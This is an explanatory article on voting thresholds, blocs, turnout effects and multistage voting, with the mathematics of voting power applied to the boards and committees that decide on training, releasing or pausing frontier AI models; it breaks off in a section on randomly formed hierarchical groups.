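# Voting thresholds and minority control in bodies that govern frontier AI

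## How a minority can decide a vote

A minority controls a vote when fewer than half of a body's members settle what the whole body decides. Suppose a company board of nine members, with one vote each, must decide whether to release a frontier AI model, one at or near the limit of what AI systems can do. Under ordinary rules, three or four members can control the decision even though the proposal needs five votes to pass. Whether that is welcome depends on who they are and what they want, because the same rule may let a few directors stop a dangerous release or keep the rest from stopping it.

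Suppose that four of the nine want the model held back. A group of members who intend to vote the same way is a faction, and a faction whose members all do so is a bloc. Cohesion is the probability that a member of a faction votes as the faction intends. If cohesion is 0.9 and each member's decision is independent of the others', all four vote as intended in 0.9⁴, or about 66%, of votes, so the faction fails to act as a bloc about one time in three. Abizadeh and Vetta (2022), in *The Blocker Postulates for Measures of Voting Power*, model a bloc as members who hand their votes to one lead member. They also point out that the members give up whatever they could have done separately, so a bloc can have less power than its members had between them.

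The board also needs a threshold, the number or share of votes required to pass a proposal. Its rules must state the threshold's base, which may be all members, the members present, or the votes cast. If three directors vote for release, two vote against and four abstain, release has a majority of the votes cast but not the five votes needed for a majority of all nine members. *Complexities of Majority Voting* (Miller, 2015) calls the first rule simple majority and the second absolute majority. The two rules give the same result when nobody abstains. A supermajority is a threshold above one half, such as two thirds, which on this board means six votes. Turnout is the share of eligible voters who vote, here five of nine, and a quorum is the minimum attendance or participation required for a valid vote.

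A faction's critical share is the smallest share of all members with which it gets its way, either for certain or with a stated probability. When five of nine votes pass a proposal, a bloc needs five members (56%) to be certain of passing one. If the other directors vote by independent coin toss, a bloc needs only three members (33%) to succeed at least 85% of the time, since three succeed with probability 57/64, or about 89%.

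A minority can reach control by three routes.

- Several stages: in multistage voting the result of one vote decides who votes, or what they vote on, in the next, so if five directors form a binding caucus (a subgroup that votes privately first and whose members must then all vote for the winning side), three of them can commit all five votes and decide for nine.
- A high threshold: if release needs six of nine votes, four directors can stop it.
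- Absent voters: if only five directors attend, five make a quorum and a majority of those present is enough, three votes carry the board.

### Passing and blocking

On a nine-member board that needs six votes to approve a release, four directors can block a release but cannot approve one. They are a blocking minority, a group too small to pass a proposal but large enough to defeat it. Coleman (1968), in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act*, treated the formal power to initiate action, the power to prevent it, and the power of the whole body to act as separate quantities. *Coalitions & Voting Power in the Greek Parliament of 2012* (2018) gives definitions for single members based on counting the ways a vote can split. Nine directors can split into Yes and No in 2⁹ = 512 ways. A member's power to initiate is the share of failing splits that would pass if that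 member switched to Yes. A member's power to prevent is the share of passing splits that would fail if that member switched to No. The board's power to act is the share of all splits that pass.

| Votes needed, of all nine members | Board's power to act | One member's power to initiate | One member's power to prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 27% | 27% |
| 6 | 25% | 15% | 43% |
| 7 | 9% | 6% | 61% |
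| 9 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 100% |

These figures isolate the effect of the voting rule by treating every split as equally likely, which would not be true of any real board. At a bare majority, a member's power to initiate action equals its power to prevent it. Raising the threshold by one vote nearly halves each member's power to initiate and increases the power to prevent by more than half. It also makes the board as a whole less able to act. Coleman found that the original structure of the United Nations Security Council, with its vetoes, left it nearly unable to act, and that its later enlargement reduced its power to act even further.

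Whether a faction needs the power to pass a proposal or only the power to block one depends on the default outcome, which is what happens if no proposal passes. With the threshold still at six, if the model stays in the laboratory until the board approves its release, the four cautious directors can prevent its release by blocking approval. If the company will instead release the model on Friday unless the board votes to stop it, the same four directors need two more votes under the same threshold, and any four directors who favour release can get their way by blocking the vote to stop it.

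Miller points out that a supermajority rule favours the status quo. Raising the threshold for "important decisions" therefore protects whatever happens by default, whether or not that is the careful course. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rocket launch, before which every station answers in turn and a single "no-go" holds the rocket. Launching requires unanimity, and the default is to wait. If the launch went ahead by default and aborting it required unanimity, any single station could force the launch by refusing to abort.

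### Votes held and power held

So far each member has had one vote, but shareholders have as many votes as their shares carry. A shareholder's share of the votes can differ from their share of the power. Suppose three shareholders hold 80, 19 and 1 of 100 votes. If a proposal needs all 100 votes to pass, the three have equal power, because each can block it and none can pass it without the other two.

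The results differ at other thresholds. A shareholder is decisive if changing their vote would change the outcome while the other votes stay fixed. For each shareholder, the other two can vote in four ways, and the last three columns of the table below show in how many of those ways that shareholder is decisive.

| Votes needed, of 100 held | Who can pass a proposal | Holder of 80 | Holder of 19 | Holder of 1 |
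|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 to 80 | Holder of 80 alone | 4 of 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 81 | Holder of 80 with either of the others | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| 82 to 99 | Holders of 80 and 19 together | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 0 |
| 100 | All three together | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 |

The smallest holder gains power at a threshold of 81, loses all of it at 82 and regains it at 100, without buying or selling a share. Petróczy and Csató (2023), in *Voting power in the Council of the European Union*, give a similar example with weights of 4, 2 and 1. The largest voter decides alone when four votes are enough, and all three voters have equal power when seven are needed. Geronimo (2017), in *De Facto Control*, applies this reasoning to Philippine limits on foreign ownership. With holdings of 50, 49 and 1% and a threshold of 51%, the two smaller holders have the same power, because either can give the largest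 holder enough votes but they cannot reach the threshold together. A legal cap on shareholdings can therefore fail to limit control.

People have long confused a share of the votes with a share of the power. Felsenthal and Machover (2004), in *Voting Power Measurement*, credit the first criticism of this mistake to Luther Martin, a delegate to the American Constitutional Convention of 1787, who feared that the large states would vote as blocs in the House of Representatives and have more than their fair share of power. They add that his general point was right but didn't apply to the House, where power would have been almost exactly proportional to votes. The confusion persists, and Leech (2001), in *An Empirical Comparison of the Performance of Classical Power Indices*, gives an example from the International Monetary Fund, where people often credited the United States with 18% of the power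 because it had about 18% of the votes.

Scholars disagree about what a measure of voting power should capture. The Penrose–Banzhaf measure, used in the table above, counts how often a voter is decisive and so treats power as influence over the outcome. The Shapley–Shubik index began as a measure of the share a voter could expect of a fixed prize divided among the winners. Felsenthal and Machover object that most votes have no such prize. Their objection is persuasive for a vote on releasing a model, because the consequences fall on winners, losers and outsiders alike. The index also gives each of nine equal directors one ninth under both simple majority and unanimity, so it misses the change in absolute power that matters most to someone choosing between those rules.

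### Who votes on frontier AI, and on what

Control of a company board depends partly on who chooses its directors. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that a trust designed for five financially disinterested trustees appoints and removes four of Anthropic's seven directors, and that the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the choice of the other three directors. At OpenAI, a non-profit foundation appoints and removes every director of the commercial company.

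Some companies also have safety committees. OpenAI's committee sits within its foundation and can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reports that a board of four company officers at the technology group G42 oversees all frontier model operations, including decisions to escalate a concern. A four-member board can tie, so the default outcome matters even when a decision needs only a simple majority.

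Many of the most important decisions involve no vote. Stokel-Walker reports that OpenAI's internal advisory group recommends safeguards, and that the chief executive or a designated alternate then decides whether a model is safe enough to release. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) describes Anthropic's policy as built around executive review and the company's own decisions on deployment. A law professor whom Stokel-Walker interviewed recalled no explicit mandate that such questions go to Anthropic's board. Where one executive decides, voting rules matter in choosing the people who can appoint or dismiss that executive.

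Power is more uneven outside the companies. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that independent evaluators can warn but cannot stop anything, and that governments can regulate only within their borders. Governments can also pressure a company without a formal decision. *The Law of Stop* (2026) recounts that OpenAI delayed its GPT-5.6 model, under protest, at the request of the United States government, although the executive order on frontier AI then in force did not say who could order a deployment halt. International bodies instead shape the law. The Council of the European Union, one of the Union's two legislative bodies, takes many decisions by a supermajority that requires 55% of member states and 65% of the population.

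Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considers a scenario where the American government runs a single project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in all cognitive areas. She proposes a board of technical experts that would have to approve training new models or giving the project's systems wider permissions.

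Bodies that govern frontier AI decide whether to train a model, whether to release it, whether to pause work under way, and whom to appoint to make these decisions. What happens when a vote fails tends to depend on the kind of decision. A model usually stays unreleased until somebody approves it, so a blocking minority can hold it back. Work usually continues if a proposal to pause it fails, so a blocking minority can keep it going. A director or executive stays in office if a vote to dismiss them fails. A body that requires the same supermajority for every decision would therefore favour caution in votes on release but continued work in votes on pauses, perhaps without anyone having intended it.

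### What each kind of evidence can show

The mathematics of voting gives exact results, but only for voters who behave as assumed. Coleman said his analysis gives no basis for predicting behaviour, though it is a useful input to such predictions, and Leech says a power index cannot predict any particular vote. The theory can still be tested. Leech computed the Shapley–Shubik and Banzhaf indices for shareholders in a large sample of British companies and compared them with what case studies and market experience suggested about who controlled such firms. Only the Banzhaf index was consistent with that evidence. This gives the index some support, although the evidence on control was indirect and came only from companies.

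In laboratory experiments, researchers can assign people a voting rule, change one feature of it and observe whether factions hold together or voters stay away. This tests behaviour directly, but the stakes are small and the participants will not have to work together afterwards. Recorded votes come from bodies with real stakes, mostly parliaments and shareholder meetings unrelated to AI. They show who won and who was absent, but they can miss power that nobody needed to use openly. Leech notes that shareholder attendance at company meetings is often low, and that many fund managers with large holdings had a policy of avoiding voting and either backed the management or pressed it privately.

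Charters, bylaws and company policies are the best evidence of the formal rules at AI companies, but they reveal little about what happens when people invoke those rules. OpenAI's board had the authority to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, and did so on 17 November 2023. Four days later, after a revolt by employees and heavy pressure from investors, he was back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

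## A united group among independent voters

If three directors on a board of nine always vote together and the other six vote by coin toss, the three win about 89% of votes, because the six usually split fairly evenly and the three then decide the result. In larger bodies, a united group can have similar influence with a much smaller share of the votes. Lionel Penrose, a British psychiatrist and geneticist, analysed such groups in a 1946 paper and in a short book, *On the objective study of crowd behaviour* (1952).

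### Penrose's resolute bloc

In Penrose's model, a resolute bloc of B members votes together, while m other members each vote yes or no independently and with equal probability. Nobody abstains, and a simple majority wins.

Suppose the bloc wants a yes. Count each yes as +1 and each no as −1, so that the bloc adds B to the total. The others' total averages zero but varies from one vote to the next. Each independent voter adds 1 to its variance, which makes the variance m and the standard deviation, a measure of its typical distance from zero, √m. The bloc loses only if the others' noes outnumber their yeses by more than B, leaving aside ties. When m is large the others' total closely follows a normal distribution, the bell curve of probability theory, so the bloc's chance of winning is about

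Φ(B/√m),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below x.

In a body of 10,000, if 100 members vote as a bloc and the other 9,900 vote independently, each equally likely to vote yes or no, the margin among those 9,900 has a standard deviation of 99.5 votes. The bloc's 100 votes are worth about one standard deviation, so it wins about 84% of the time. A bloc of 200, only 2% of the members, wins about 98% of the time.

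Under the square-root law, a bloc must grow with the square root of the number of other voters to keep the same chance of winning, so the share of the body it needs shrinks as the body grows. To win 98% of the time, a bloc needs about 18 members in a body of 100, 200 in a body of 10,000 (2%), and 2,000 in a body of a million (0.2%).

No approximation is needed for a small board, because the ways the other directors can vote are easy to count. Six directors can vote in 64 ways. A bloc of three needs two of the six to reach five votes, so it loses only if none of them agrees with it (one way) or exactly one does (six ways). It wins in the remaining 57.

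| Bloc on a board of nine | Other votes it needs | Exact chance of winning | Φ(B/√m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 of 8 | 63.7% | 63.8% |
| 2 | 3 of 7 | 77.3% | 77.5% |
| 3 | 2 of 6 | 89.1% | 89.0% |
| 4 | 1 of 5 | 96.9% | 96.3% |
| 5 | none | 100% | 99.4% |

The formula is accurate to within a percentage point even here, although it misses the certainty that comes with a fifth vote.

Some of these wins don't depend on the bloc's votes. Gelman (2003), in *Forming Voting Blocs and Coalitions as a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, calculates that a bloc of three on a board of nine is decisive in 50 of the 64 cases. In the other 14, at least five of the six independent voters agree and decide the result themselves. The bloc is on their side in seven of those, which brings its wins to 57. Even someone with no vote would like the result half the time, so 50% is the baseline for a chance of winning. Gelman, Katz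 and Tuerlinckx (2002), in *The Mathematics and Statistics of Voting Power*, give a normal approximation for the chance that a voter with many votes is decisive, which for a bloc is 2Φ(B/√m) − 1. By this approximation, the bloc of 100 among 10,000 decides about 69% of votes and the bloc of 200 about 96%. The approximation also covers unequal holdings, such as those of shareholders, with √m replaced by the square root of the sum of the others' squared holdings.

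Kirsch, in *On Penrose's square-root law and beyond*, attributes the randomness in this coin-toss model to the proposals. Voters have reasons for their choices, but an observer who doesn't know which proposal will come next has no grounds for expecting a yes over a no. That justifies giving each voter an even chance of voting yes or no, but not treating the voters as independent of one another, which is the main point of dispute over Penrose's model.

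### Absent voters and disloyal members

Suppose that everyone in the bloc votes but only a fraction t of the others do. The votes of tm people now make up the others' total, so its standard deviation falls to √(tm) and the bloc's chance of winning rises to about

Φ(B/√(tm)).

Cutting turnout to a quarter halves the bloc size needed for a given chance of winning. Low turnout can also let a minority guarantee control, because a bloc cannot lose if it outnumbers everyone else who votes, which happens when B > tm. If b is the bloc's share of all members, this condition becomes b > t(1 − b), or b > t/(1 + t).

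| Turnout among the others | Chance of winning for a bloc of 100 in 10,000 | Share of members above which control is certain |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 84% | 50% |
| 50% | 92% | 33.3% |
| 30% | 97% | 23.1% |
| 10% | 99.9% | 9.1% |

A bloc needs far fewer members to be nearly certain of winning a vote than to be completely certain. In a body of 10,000 where 30% of the members outside the bloc vote, a bloc needs 2,308 members to be sure of winning every vote, but a bloc of 100 wins 97% of the time if the other voters split at random. The larger figure holds even if every other voter opposes the bloc. Both figures assume that a proposal passes with a majority of the votes cast. If it needs a majority of all members, each absence counts against it, and low turnout helps only those who want to block it.

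A faction also loses strength when some of its members vote against it. If each member votes with the faction with probability c, its cohesion, and otherwise votes for the other side, a member contributes c − (1 − c) = 2c − 1 votes on average. The faction's average lead is then B(2c − 1), so it has no advantage at c = 0.5. With cohesion of 0.75, a faction of 200 can expect 150 votes for its side and 50 against, a lead of 100. Its chance of winning is about 84%, the same as that of a fully united faction half its size.

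Defections are themselves random and add 4c(1 − c)B to the variance. The chance of winning with both turnout and cohesion included is therefore about

Φ( B(2c − 1) / √(tm + 4c(1 − c)B) ).

In the example, the extra variance is only 150, against 9,800 from the other voters, so the faction's chance of winning falls almost entirely because its expected lead is smaller. A faction can limit this loss by persuading its dissenters to abstain. If all 50 abstain instead of voting for the other side, the expected lead is 150 and the chance of winning rises to about 93%. On the nine-member board, three directors with cohesion of 0.9 win about 82% of votes, compared with 89% if they never disagree.

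### When the other voters lean together

In a large body, the square-root law can fail if the other members lean even slightly against the bloc. Suppose a bloc of 200 faces 9,800 other members, each of whom votes against it with probability 0.51 instead of 0.5. On average, their votes go against the bloc by 2% of 9,800, or 196 votes, which nearly cancels the bloc's 200. The bloc's chance of winning drops from 98% to about 52%. With the same lean, a bloc of 100 would win only 16% of the time.

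This problem gets worse as the body grows, because the other voters' expected lead rises in proportion to their number, while a bloc sized by the square-root law grows only with the square root. Among a million voters, a bloc of 2,000 would face an expected opposing lead of nearly 20,000. A lean against the bloc matters much less on a small board. If each of six independent directors leans 51 to 49 against a bloc of three, the bloc's chance of winning falls by only one percentage point, to 88%. If they lean 60 to 40, its chance is still 77%.

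A known, constant lean is still too simple to describe real voters. *The Mathematics and Statistics of Voting Power* points out that such a lean shifts the average result but leaves far too little variation around it. If a million people voted independently with even odds, the gap between the two sides would typically be about a tenth of a percentage point, and large elections are seldom that close.

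In *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004) tested the assumption of independence against election results. If voters are independent, the winning margin, as a share of the vote, should shrink in proportion to n^(−0.5) as the number of voters n rises. In state-level results of American presidential elections from 1960 to 2000, the best-fitting exponent was −0.16, so margins were only slightly smaller in states with more voters. The relationship was similarly weak in elections to state legislatures and both houses of Congress, and in European national elections.

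They also ran a simulation to find out why. They took the presidential vote in each congressional district, removed the national swing from every election year, and randomly assigned the districts to artificial states, so that neighbouring districts no longer tended to move together. The best exponent was now −0.494, almost exactly what independence implies. Shared swings in opinion therefore explain why the square-root rule fails in the real data, which is strong evidence against using Penrose's formula to forecast large elections.

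The dispute began over a different use of the same assumption. *Penrose’s Square-Root Rule and the EU Council of Ministers* recounts that Penrose proposed a square-root rule for the United Nations General Assembly in 1946. Under it, a country with a hundred times the population of another would get ten times as many votes. The argument was that a citizen's chance of deciding a national vote falls only with the square root of the country's population, so votes in proportion to population would give citizens of large countries too much power. Gelman and colleagues found that this chance falls roughly in proportion to population itself, and concluded that proportional weights are basically fair.

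Defenders of the traditional measures answer that voting power is an ability the rules give voters, however voters use it. In a passage that Gelman and colleagues quote, Leech argues that the method counts every possible outcome because each voter has the right to choose either way. Gelman and colleagues reply that treating all voters equally does not require treating all combinations of votes as equally likely, since interchangeable voters can still tend to vote alike.

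Leech's defence is reasonable for comparing rules before anyone knows who will sit on a board. It does not support the claim that a bloc of 200 will win 98% of votes in a body of 10,000, because that is a forecast and depends on how the other 9,800 actually vote. The election data come from electorates of thousands or millions, so they don't show how far nine directors depart from independence, but directors who have read the same safety evaluation before a vote on releasing a model could easily vote the same way.

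In Kirsch's first model of correlated voters, a society has a "common belief", a number Z between −1 and 1 that changes from one proposal to the next and is as likely to be positive as negative. Given Z, each person votes yes with probability (1 + Z)/2. When Z is 0, each vote is a fair coin toss, and when Z is 1, everyone votes yes. If the typical strength of the common belief doesn't depend on the size of the population, the expected margin grows in proportion to the number of voters. The square-root law holds only if the common belief weakens faster than 1/√N as the population N grows.

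Kirsch wanted to find fair voting weights for countries and did not include a resolute bloc in the model, but the effect on one can be calculated. If Z varies normally around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1, the other members often split about 55 to 45 one way or the other, and the bloc of 200 in 10,000 wins about 58% of votes. To win 98%, it would need about 17% of the members instead of 2%. If every value of Z from −1 to 1 is equally likely, the bloc of 200 wins only about 51%, barely better than having no votes. Under the same assumption, a bloc of three on the nine-member board would do better. Every number of supporters among the other six, from none to all, is equally likely, so the bloc finds the two it needs with probability 5/7, or 71%.

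In Kirsch's second model the voters influence each other directly. A coupling constant J measures how strongly each is drawn towards the average of the rest. Below J = 1 the square-root law still holds, but imitation multiplies the others' typical margin by 1/√(1 − J). At J = 0.75 that margin doubles, and so does the bloc needed to overcome it. Above J = 1 the pattern changes abruptly, and the expected margin becomes proportional to the number of voters. At J = 1.2 a large group splits about 83 to 17 almost every time, and a small bloc gets the result it wants only if the majority happens to be on its side.

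The effect of correlation on a bloc depends on whom the other voters imitate as much as on how strongly. With J = 0.75 and a bloc of 100 among 10,000 voters, if the others copy one another but ignore the bloc, its chance of winning falls to about 69%, from 84% when they vote independently. If they pay the bloc's members the same attention as anyone else, the bloc gains an average lead of 300 votes among them, on top of its own 100, and its chance rises to about 98%.

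Kirsch favours the square-root rule for constitutions, even though his models can reproduce the results that Gelman and colleagues reported. He argues that constitutions are meant to last, while patterns of correlation change within a few years, and that the decline of churches, parties and unions may be making voters more independent. He also thinks protecting small countries from large ones matters more than the reverse. These are arguments about how to write a fair rule under uncertainty, and he offers no data showing that voters are becoming more independent.

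### Why blocs form and dissolve

Penrose assumed the bloc was united. In his paper on coalitions, Gelman explains why voters who do not already agree might bind themselves to vote together, and why they might later stop. In his model, each voter is equally likely to favour either side, and every bloc is a binding caucus. He measures a voter's power by how often that voter is decisive.

| Arrangement of nine voters | Power of a bloc member | Power of a voter outside | Average power |
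|---|---|---|---|
| No blocs | – | 27.3% | 27.3% |
| One bloc of three | 39.1% | 15.6% | 23.4% |
| One bloc of five | 37.5% | 0% | 20.8% |
| Three blocs of three | 25.0% | – | 25.0% |

If three voters form the only bloc, a member is decisive when two conditions both hold. The other two members must disagree, which happens half the time, and the bloc must be decisive on the board, which happens in 50 of 64 cases. The chance of both is 39.1%. Joining clearly benefits these three, but the other six lose almost half their power. They can raise their power from 15.6% to 25% by forming two blocs of their own. All nine voters are then in blocs, and each has less power than when there were no blocs.

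Gelman compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person gains by acting selfishly but everyone loses if all do so. Here the selfish act is to cooperate with a few colleagues at the expense of the rest. The outcome isn't stable, because all nine can regain 27.3% by dissolving their blocs, after which any three of them will again be tempted to form one. Gelman shows this cycling for the nine voters and conjectures that it is general, so that coalitions would keep forming and breaking up even if nobody's preferences changed.

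A bloc can also grow too large for its members' interests, because each recruit makes the bloc more likely to decide the final vote but leaves every member with less say inside it. For a single bloc among n otherwise independent voters, Gelman finds that a member's power is greatest when the bloc has about 1.4√n members. In a body of 10,000, that is 140 people, each of whom is decisive about 5.7% of the time, compared with 0.8% if there were no bloc. A member who wants more personal influence therefore has reason to resist expansion well before the bloc is big enough to win 98% of votes. If everyone in the body joins a bloc, each person has about a fifth less power than if nobody had joined one.

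Two voters gain no voting power by forming a pair. Three voters with one vote each generally gain by forming a group, even if their preferences differ somewhat, as long as each one's probability of voting yes is between about 0.21 and 0.79. A large group that already agrees does not increase its members' voting power by making a pact, because a member can rarely swing the group's internal vote. For example, directors who all want a dangerous model held back would vote together without a pact.

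Members of Penrose's resolute bloc all want the same result, so they give nothing up by voting together. Members of Gelman's binding caucus sometimes have to vote against their own view, and whenever that happens, they would do better to defect. The caucus is therefore likely to become less cohesive unless it can see how its members vote or has some way to punish disloyalty.

### A minority that wins because the majority stays at home

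The turnout formula assumes that absences are random and that every member of the bloc votes. A minority can win without full turnout if its members vote at a sufficiently higher rate than the majority. A faction with 30% of the members needs a turnout more than 7/3 times that of the other 70%. In *How a minority can win*, Landgren, Juul and Strogatz (2021) show how such a difference in turnout could arise among voters who all follow the same rule.

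In the model, each voter has a fixed preference for one of two options and knows the preferences of a limited set of neighbours in a network. Voters assume that all their neighbours will vote and take the neighbourhood as a guide to the whole electorate. They vote only if their vote would create a tie or a one-vote win among themselves and their neighbours. If a voter has k neighbours on the same side and l on the other, the condition is that l − k equals 0 or 1. Voters therefore stay at home out of complacency when they are surrounded by allies, or out of dejection when they are heavily outnumbered.

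A minority can win even in a ring of nine voters, each with two neighbours. Suppose five prefer orange and four prefer purple. One orange voter sits between two purple ones, expects to lose and doesn't vote. The other four orange voters sit in a row, and the middle two see only orange neighbours, expect to win and don't vote either. The two orange voters at the ends of the row and all four purple voters have one neighbour of each colour, so they vote, and purple wins by 4 to 2.

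Landgren and her co-authors then simulated larger networks, usually with 100 voters, to find out when this happens often. When they linked voters at random, regardless of preference, minority wins were fairly rare. A minority of 20 won less than a fifth of the time even under the most favourable conditions, and no minority they tried won more than half the time. Minority wins were most likely when voters were linked to an intermediate number of others. Voters with no links all vote, so the majority wins. If every voter is linked to every other and the majority leads by at least two, nobody votes.

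Minorities did much better when people mostly knew others who agreed with them. The researchers divided the voters into two communities, one for each preference, with more links within each community than between them. The minority won more than half the time when the probability of a link between communities, divided by the probability of a link within one, was close to the ratio of minority to majority voters. At that point, minority voters see about as many opponents as allies and think the contest is close, while majority voters see mostly their own side and relax.

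The extreme case, in which everyone knows all the members of their own community, has an exact solution. As long as the majority is at least two voters larger, all of its members are complacent, so the minority wins if even one of its own members votes. Let the minority have N₋ members and the majority N₊. A minority voter sees N₋ − 1 allies and therefore votes only if linked to exactly N₋ or N₋ − 1 members of the majority. If q is the probability of that, the minority wins with probability

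1 − (1 − q)^N₋.

With 30 voters against 70 and a probability of 3/7 for each link between the communities, q is about 0.19. The minority wins more than 99% of the time, typically by about six votes to none.

However, the range of link probabilities that favours the minority narrows as the electorate grows. In the limit, the minority wins only if the probability of a link between communities exactly equals N₋/N₊. A large real electorate would be unlikely to meet that condition by chance.

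Minorities could win under a wider range of conditions in other networks. In networks where a few people have very many connections, minorities of 20 and 30 in 100 won more than half the time across a broad middle range of homophily, the tendency to be linked to people who agree. In these networks, unlike the others, a larger minority did not have a higher peak chance of winning. The researchers also scattered voters across a square and linked those who lived close together. Minorities again won most often at an intermediate range of contact. When the two sides lived mostly apart, the minority did best with a longer range, because its members had to see some opponents to avoid becoming complacent.

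Landgren and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much complacency and dejection affect real turnout, and that polls and news reports may matter more than a voter's acquaintances. Laboratory experiments give more direct evidence about how people decide whether to vote. The model also describes small boards poorly, because directors usually know one another's positions. It implies that all nine directors would skip a vote they expected to go 6 to 3, although they have a duty to attend and a record to defend. The model is more plausible for a large, scattered body, such as a company's small shareholders, who have little reason to vote unless they think the result will be close.

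## Votes in several stages

A minority can win even when everybody votes and the other side is united, if small groups vote first and their results count as votes in a later round. Suppose 27 people sit in nine groups of three. Each group decides by majority and casts one vote in a section of three groups. Each of the three sections then casts one vote in the body's final decision. These three rounds of voting are called tiers.

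The smallest faction that can win needs two of the three sections, two of the three groups in each of those sections, and two of the three people in each of those groups. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 people, or about 30% of the body, and they win even if the other 19 all oppose them. In a single vote of all 27, a faction would need 14 people.

The physicist Galam (2016), in *Geometric Vulnerability of Democratic Institutions Against Lobbying*, gives the general formula. With n tiers and groups of r, where r is odd, a faction needs (r + 1)/2 votes in each group it has to win, so its critical share is

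((r + 1)/2)ⁿ / rⁿ = (1/2)ⁿ(1 + 1/r)ⁿ.

As the groups grow, 1/r shrinks towards zero and the share approaches one half to the power of the number of tiers.

| Votes in each group | One tier | Two tiers | Three tiers | Four tiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 66.7% | 44.4% | 29.6% | 19.8% |
| 9 | 55.6% | 30.9% | 17.1% | 9.5% |
| 101 | 50.5% | 25.5% | 12.9% | 6.5% |
| Very many | 50% | 25% | 12.5% | 6.25% |

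Four tiers of 101 would require about 104 million people, but two tiers are common and already reduce the share of voters a faction needs to between a quarter and a half. Group sizes can differ between tiers. Böttcher and Kernell (2021), in *Tradeoffs in Hierarchical Voting Systems*, give an example with 81 voters, where winning a direct vote takes 41. Three groups of 27 cut that to 28, and nine groups of nine cut it to 25. They prove that, for a given number of voters and tiers, a faction needs the fewest members when groups are the same size at every tier.

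### Who sits where

Eight people out of 27 are certain to win only if they can choose their seats. They have three ways to pick two sections, 3 × 3 = 9 ways to pick two groups from each of those sections, and 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 ways to pick two seats from each of the four groups, which makes 3 × 9 × 81 = 2,187 winning placements. Eight people can occupy 27 seats in 2,220,075 ways, so if they sit at random they win about 0.1% of the time. Galam also counts the winning placements for larger minorities.

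| Faction members among 27 | Winning placements | Chance of winning from random seats |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2,187 | 0.1% |
| 9 | 35,721 | 0.8% |
| 10 | 266,085 | 3.2% |
| 11 | 1,203,903 | 9.2% |
| 12 | 3,677,346 | 21.2% |
| 13 | 7,902,198 | 39.4% |

A majority can also lose if its members are badly placed. Eight well-placed opponents are enough to win, so a faction is certain to win under every seating only if it has at least 20 members, or 74% of the body. The share a faction needs to win in this structure therefore ranges from 30% to 74%, depending on who arranges the seats.

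Galam argues that nobody could detect such an arrangement because the number of winning placements grows so fast, passing 14 million with four tiers of groups of three. But a large number of possible placements doesn't by itself show that nobody could detect the one used.

Anyone who knows the seats and everyone's loyalties can check in minutes whether a minority is about to win. The main obstacle is that people can hide their loyalties, and Galam adds that more supporters, scattered and unaware of the plan, would help disguise it. He also concedes that his model is exaggerated in many respects and is meant only to show what is formally possible.

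Milder versions happen in real elections, where the districts are the groups. Miller gives an example with five districts of three voters, in which a party with nine of the 15 votes loses because its support is concentrated in two districts. He lists the British election of 1951 and the American presidential elections of 2000 and 2016 as cases in which the side with fewer votes won. People who draw district boundaries choose which voters are grouped together. Whoever assigns directors to a company's committees can group them in a similar way, and chains of appointment like those at Anthropic and OpenAI add more tiers.

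### A caucus inside a caucus

Members of a single board can create tiers by private agreement. Suppose a board has nine directors, A to I, and A and B want to hold a model back while the other seven want to release it. A, B and C form a binding caucus, and all three also belong to a larger binding caucus with D and E.

In the inner group, A and B outvote C by two to one. In the caucus, A, B and C then outvote D and E by three to two. On the board, all five vote against release and win by five to four, so two of the nine directors (22%) have decided the outcome.

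Only two of those five votes came from people who wanted the result. In a hierarchy like that of the 27 voters, the losers in a group have no further vote, because the group passes up only the majority's choice. In a caucus the losers keep their votes, so the scheme works only if C, D and E each use theirs against their own view. There are no votes to spare at any tier, and a single defection is enough to wreck it:

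- If C defects in the caucus, release wins there by three to two. A and B must then vote for release themselves, and the board approves it unanimously.
- If C obeys in the caucus but defects on the board, release wins by five to four.
- If D or E defects on the board, release also wins by five to four.

C has to obey twice, and D and E once each. If each act of obedience has an independent probability of 0.9, the scheme succeeds 66% of the time, and at 0.75 it succeeds 32% of the time. A defector who abstains does less damage, because release then has four votes, one short of a majority of all nine. A and B still get the outcome they want if the model stays unreleased by default.

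In theory, larger bodies allow more extreme results. In a body of 101, nested caucuses of 51, 26, 14, 8, 5 and 3 would let two people control the outcome, with 49 others voting against their own wishes. It seems unlikely that 49 people would keep doing so for long.

D and E have a reason to leave the caucus, because the inner three always determine its vote, so neither D nor E is ever decisive. If both left, each would be decisive in 15.6% of votes, the figure Gelman found for a director facing one bloc of three. The arrangement therefore depends on D and E not knowing about the inner agreement, or on the inner three having something else to offer them.

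### Groups formed at random

If nobody arranges the seats, a hierarchy usually favours the majority. Galam (2005), in *Stability of leadership in bottom-up hierarchical organizations*, models an organisation that draws its members at random into small groups. Each group elects a representative by majority, the representatives form new random groups, and so on up to a president. If a share p of the people at one tier support the challengers, a group of three elects a challenger with probability

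p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

If the challengers start with exactly 50%, their share stays at 50%. If they start with less, it shrinks at every tier. From 45%, for example, it falls to 42%, 39%, 34%, 26%, 17%, 8% and 2%, and then to almost nothing at the eighth vote. If they start with more than 50%, their share grows in the same way.

A minority still has a reasonable chance of winning when there are few tiers. Galam (2008) calculates in *Sociophysics* that a side with 40% support wins the presidency about 20% of the time in a three-tier hierarchy that starts with 27 people. In a single vote of 27 people drawn at random, it would win about 14% of the time. Six tiers reduce its chance to nearly zero but require 729 people at the bottom.

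Groups of four can tie. Galam gives ties to the incumbents, on the principle that change needs a majority, so challengers need three of the four votes and win a group with probability

p⁴ + 4p³(1 − p).

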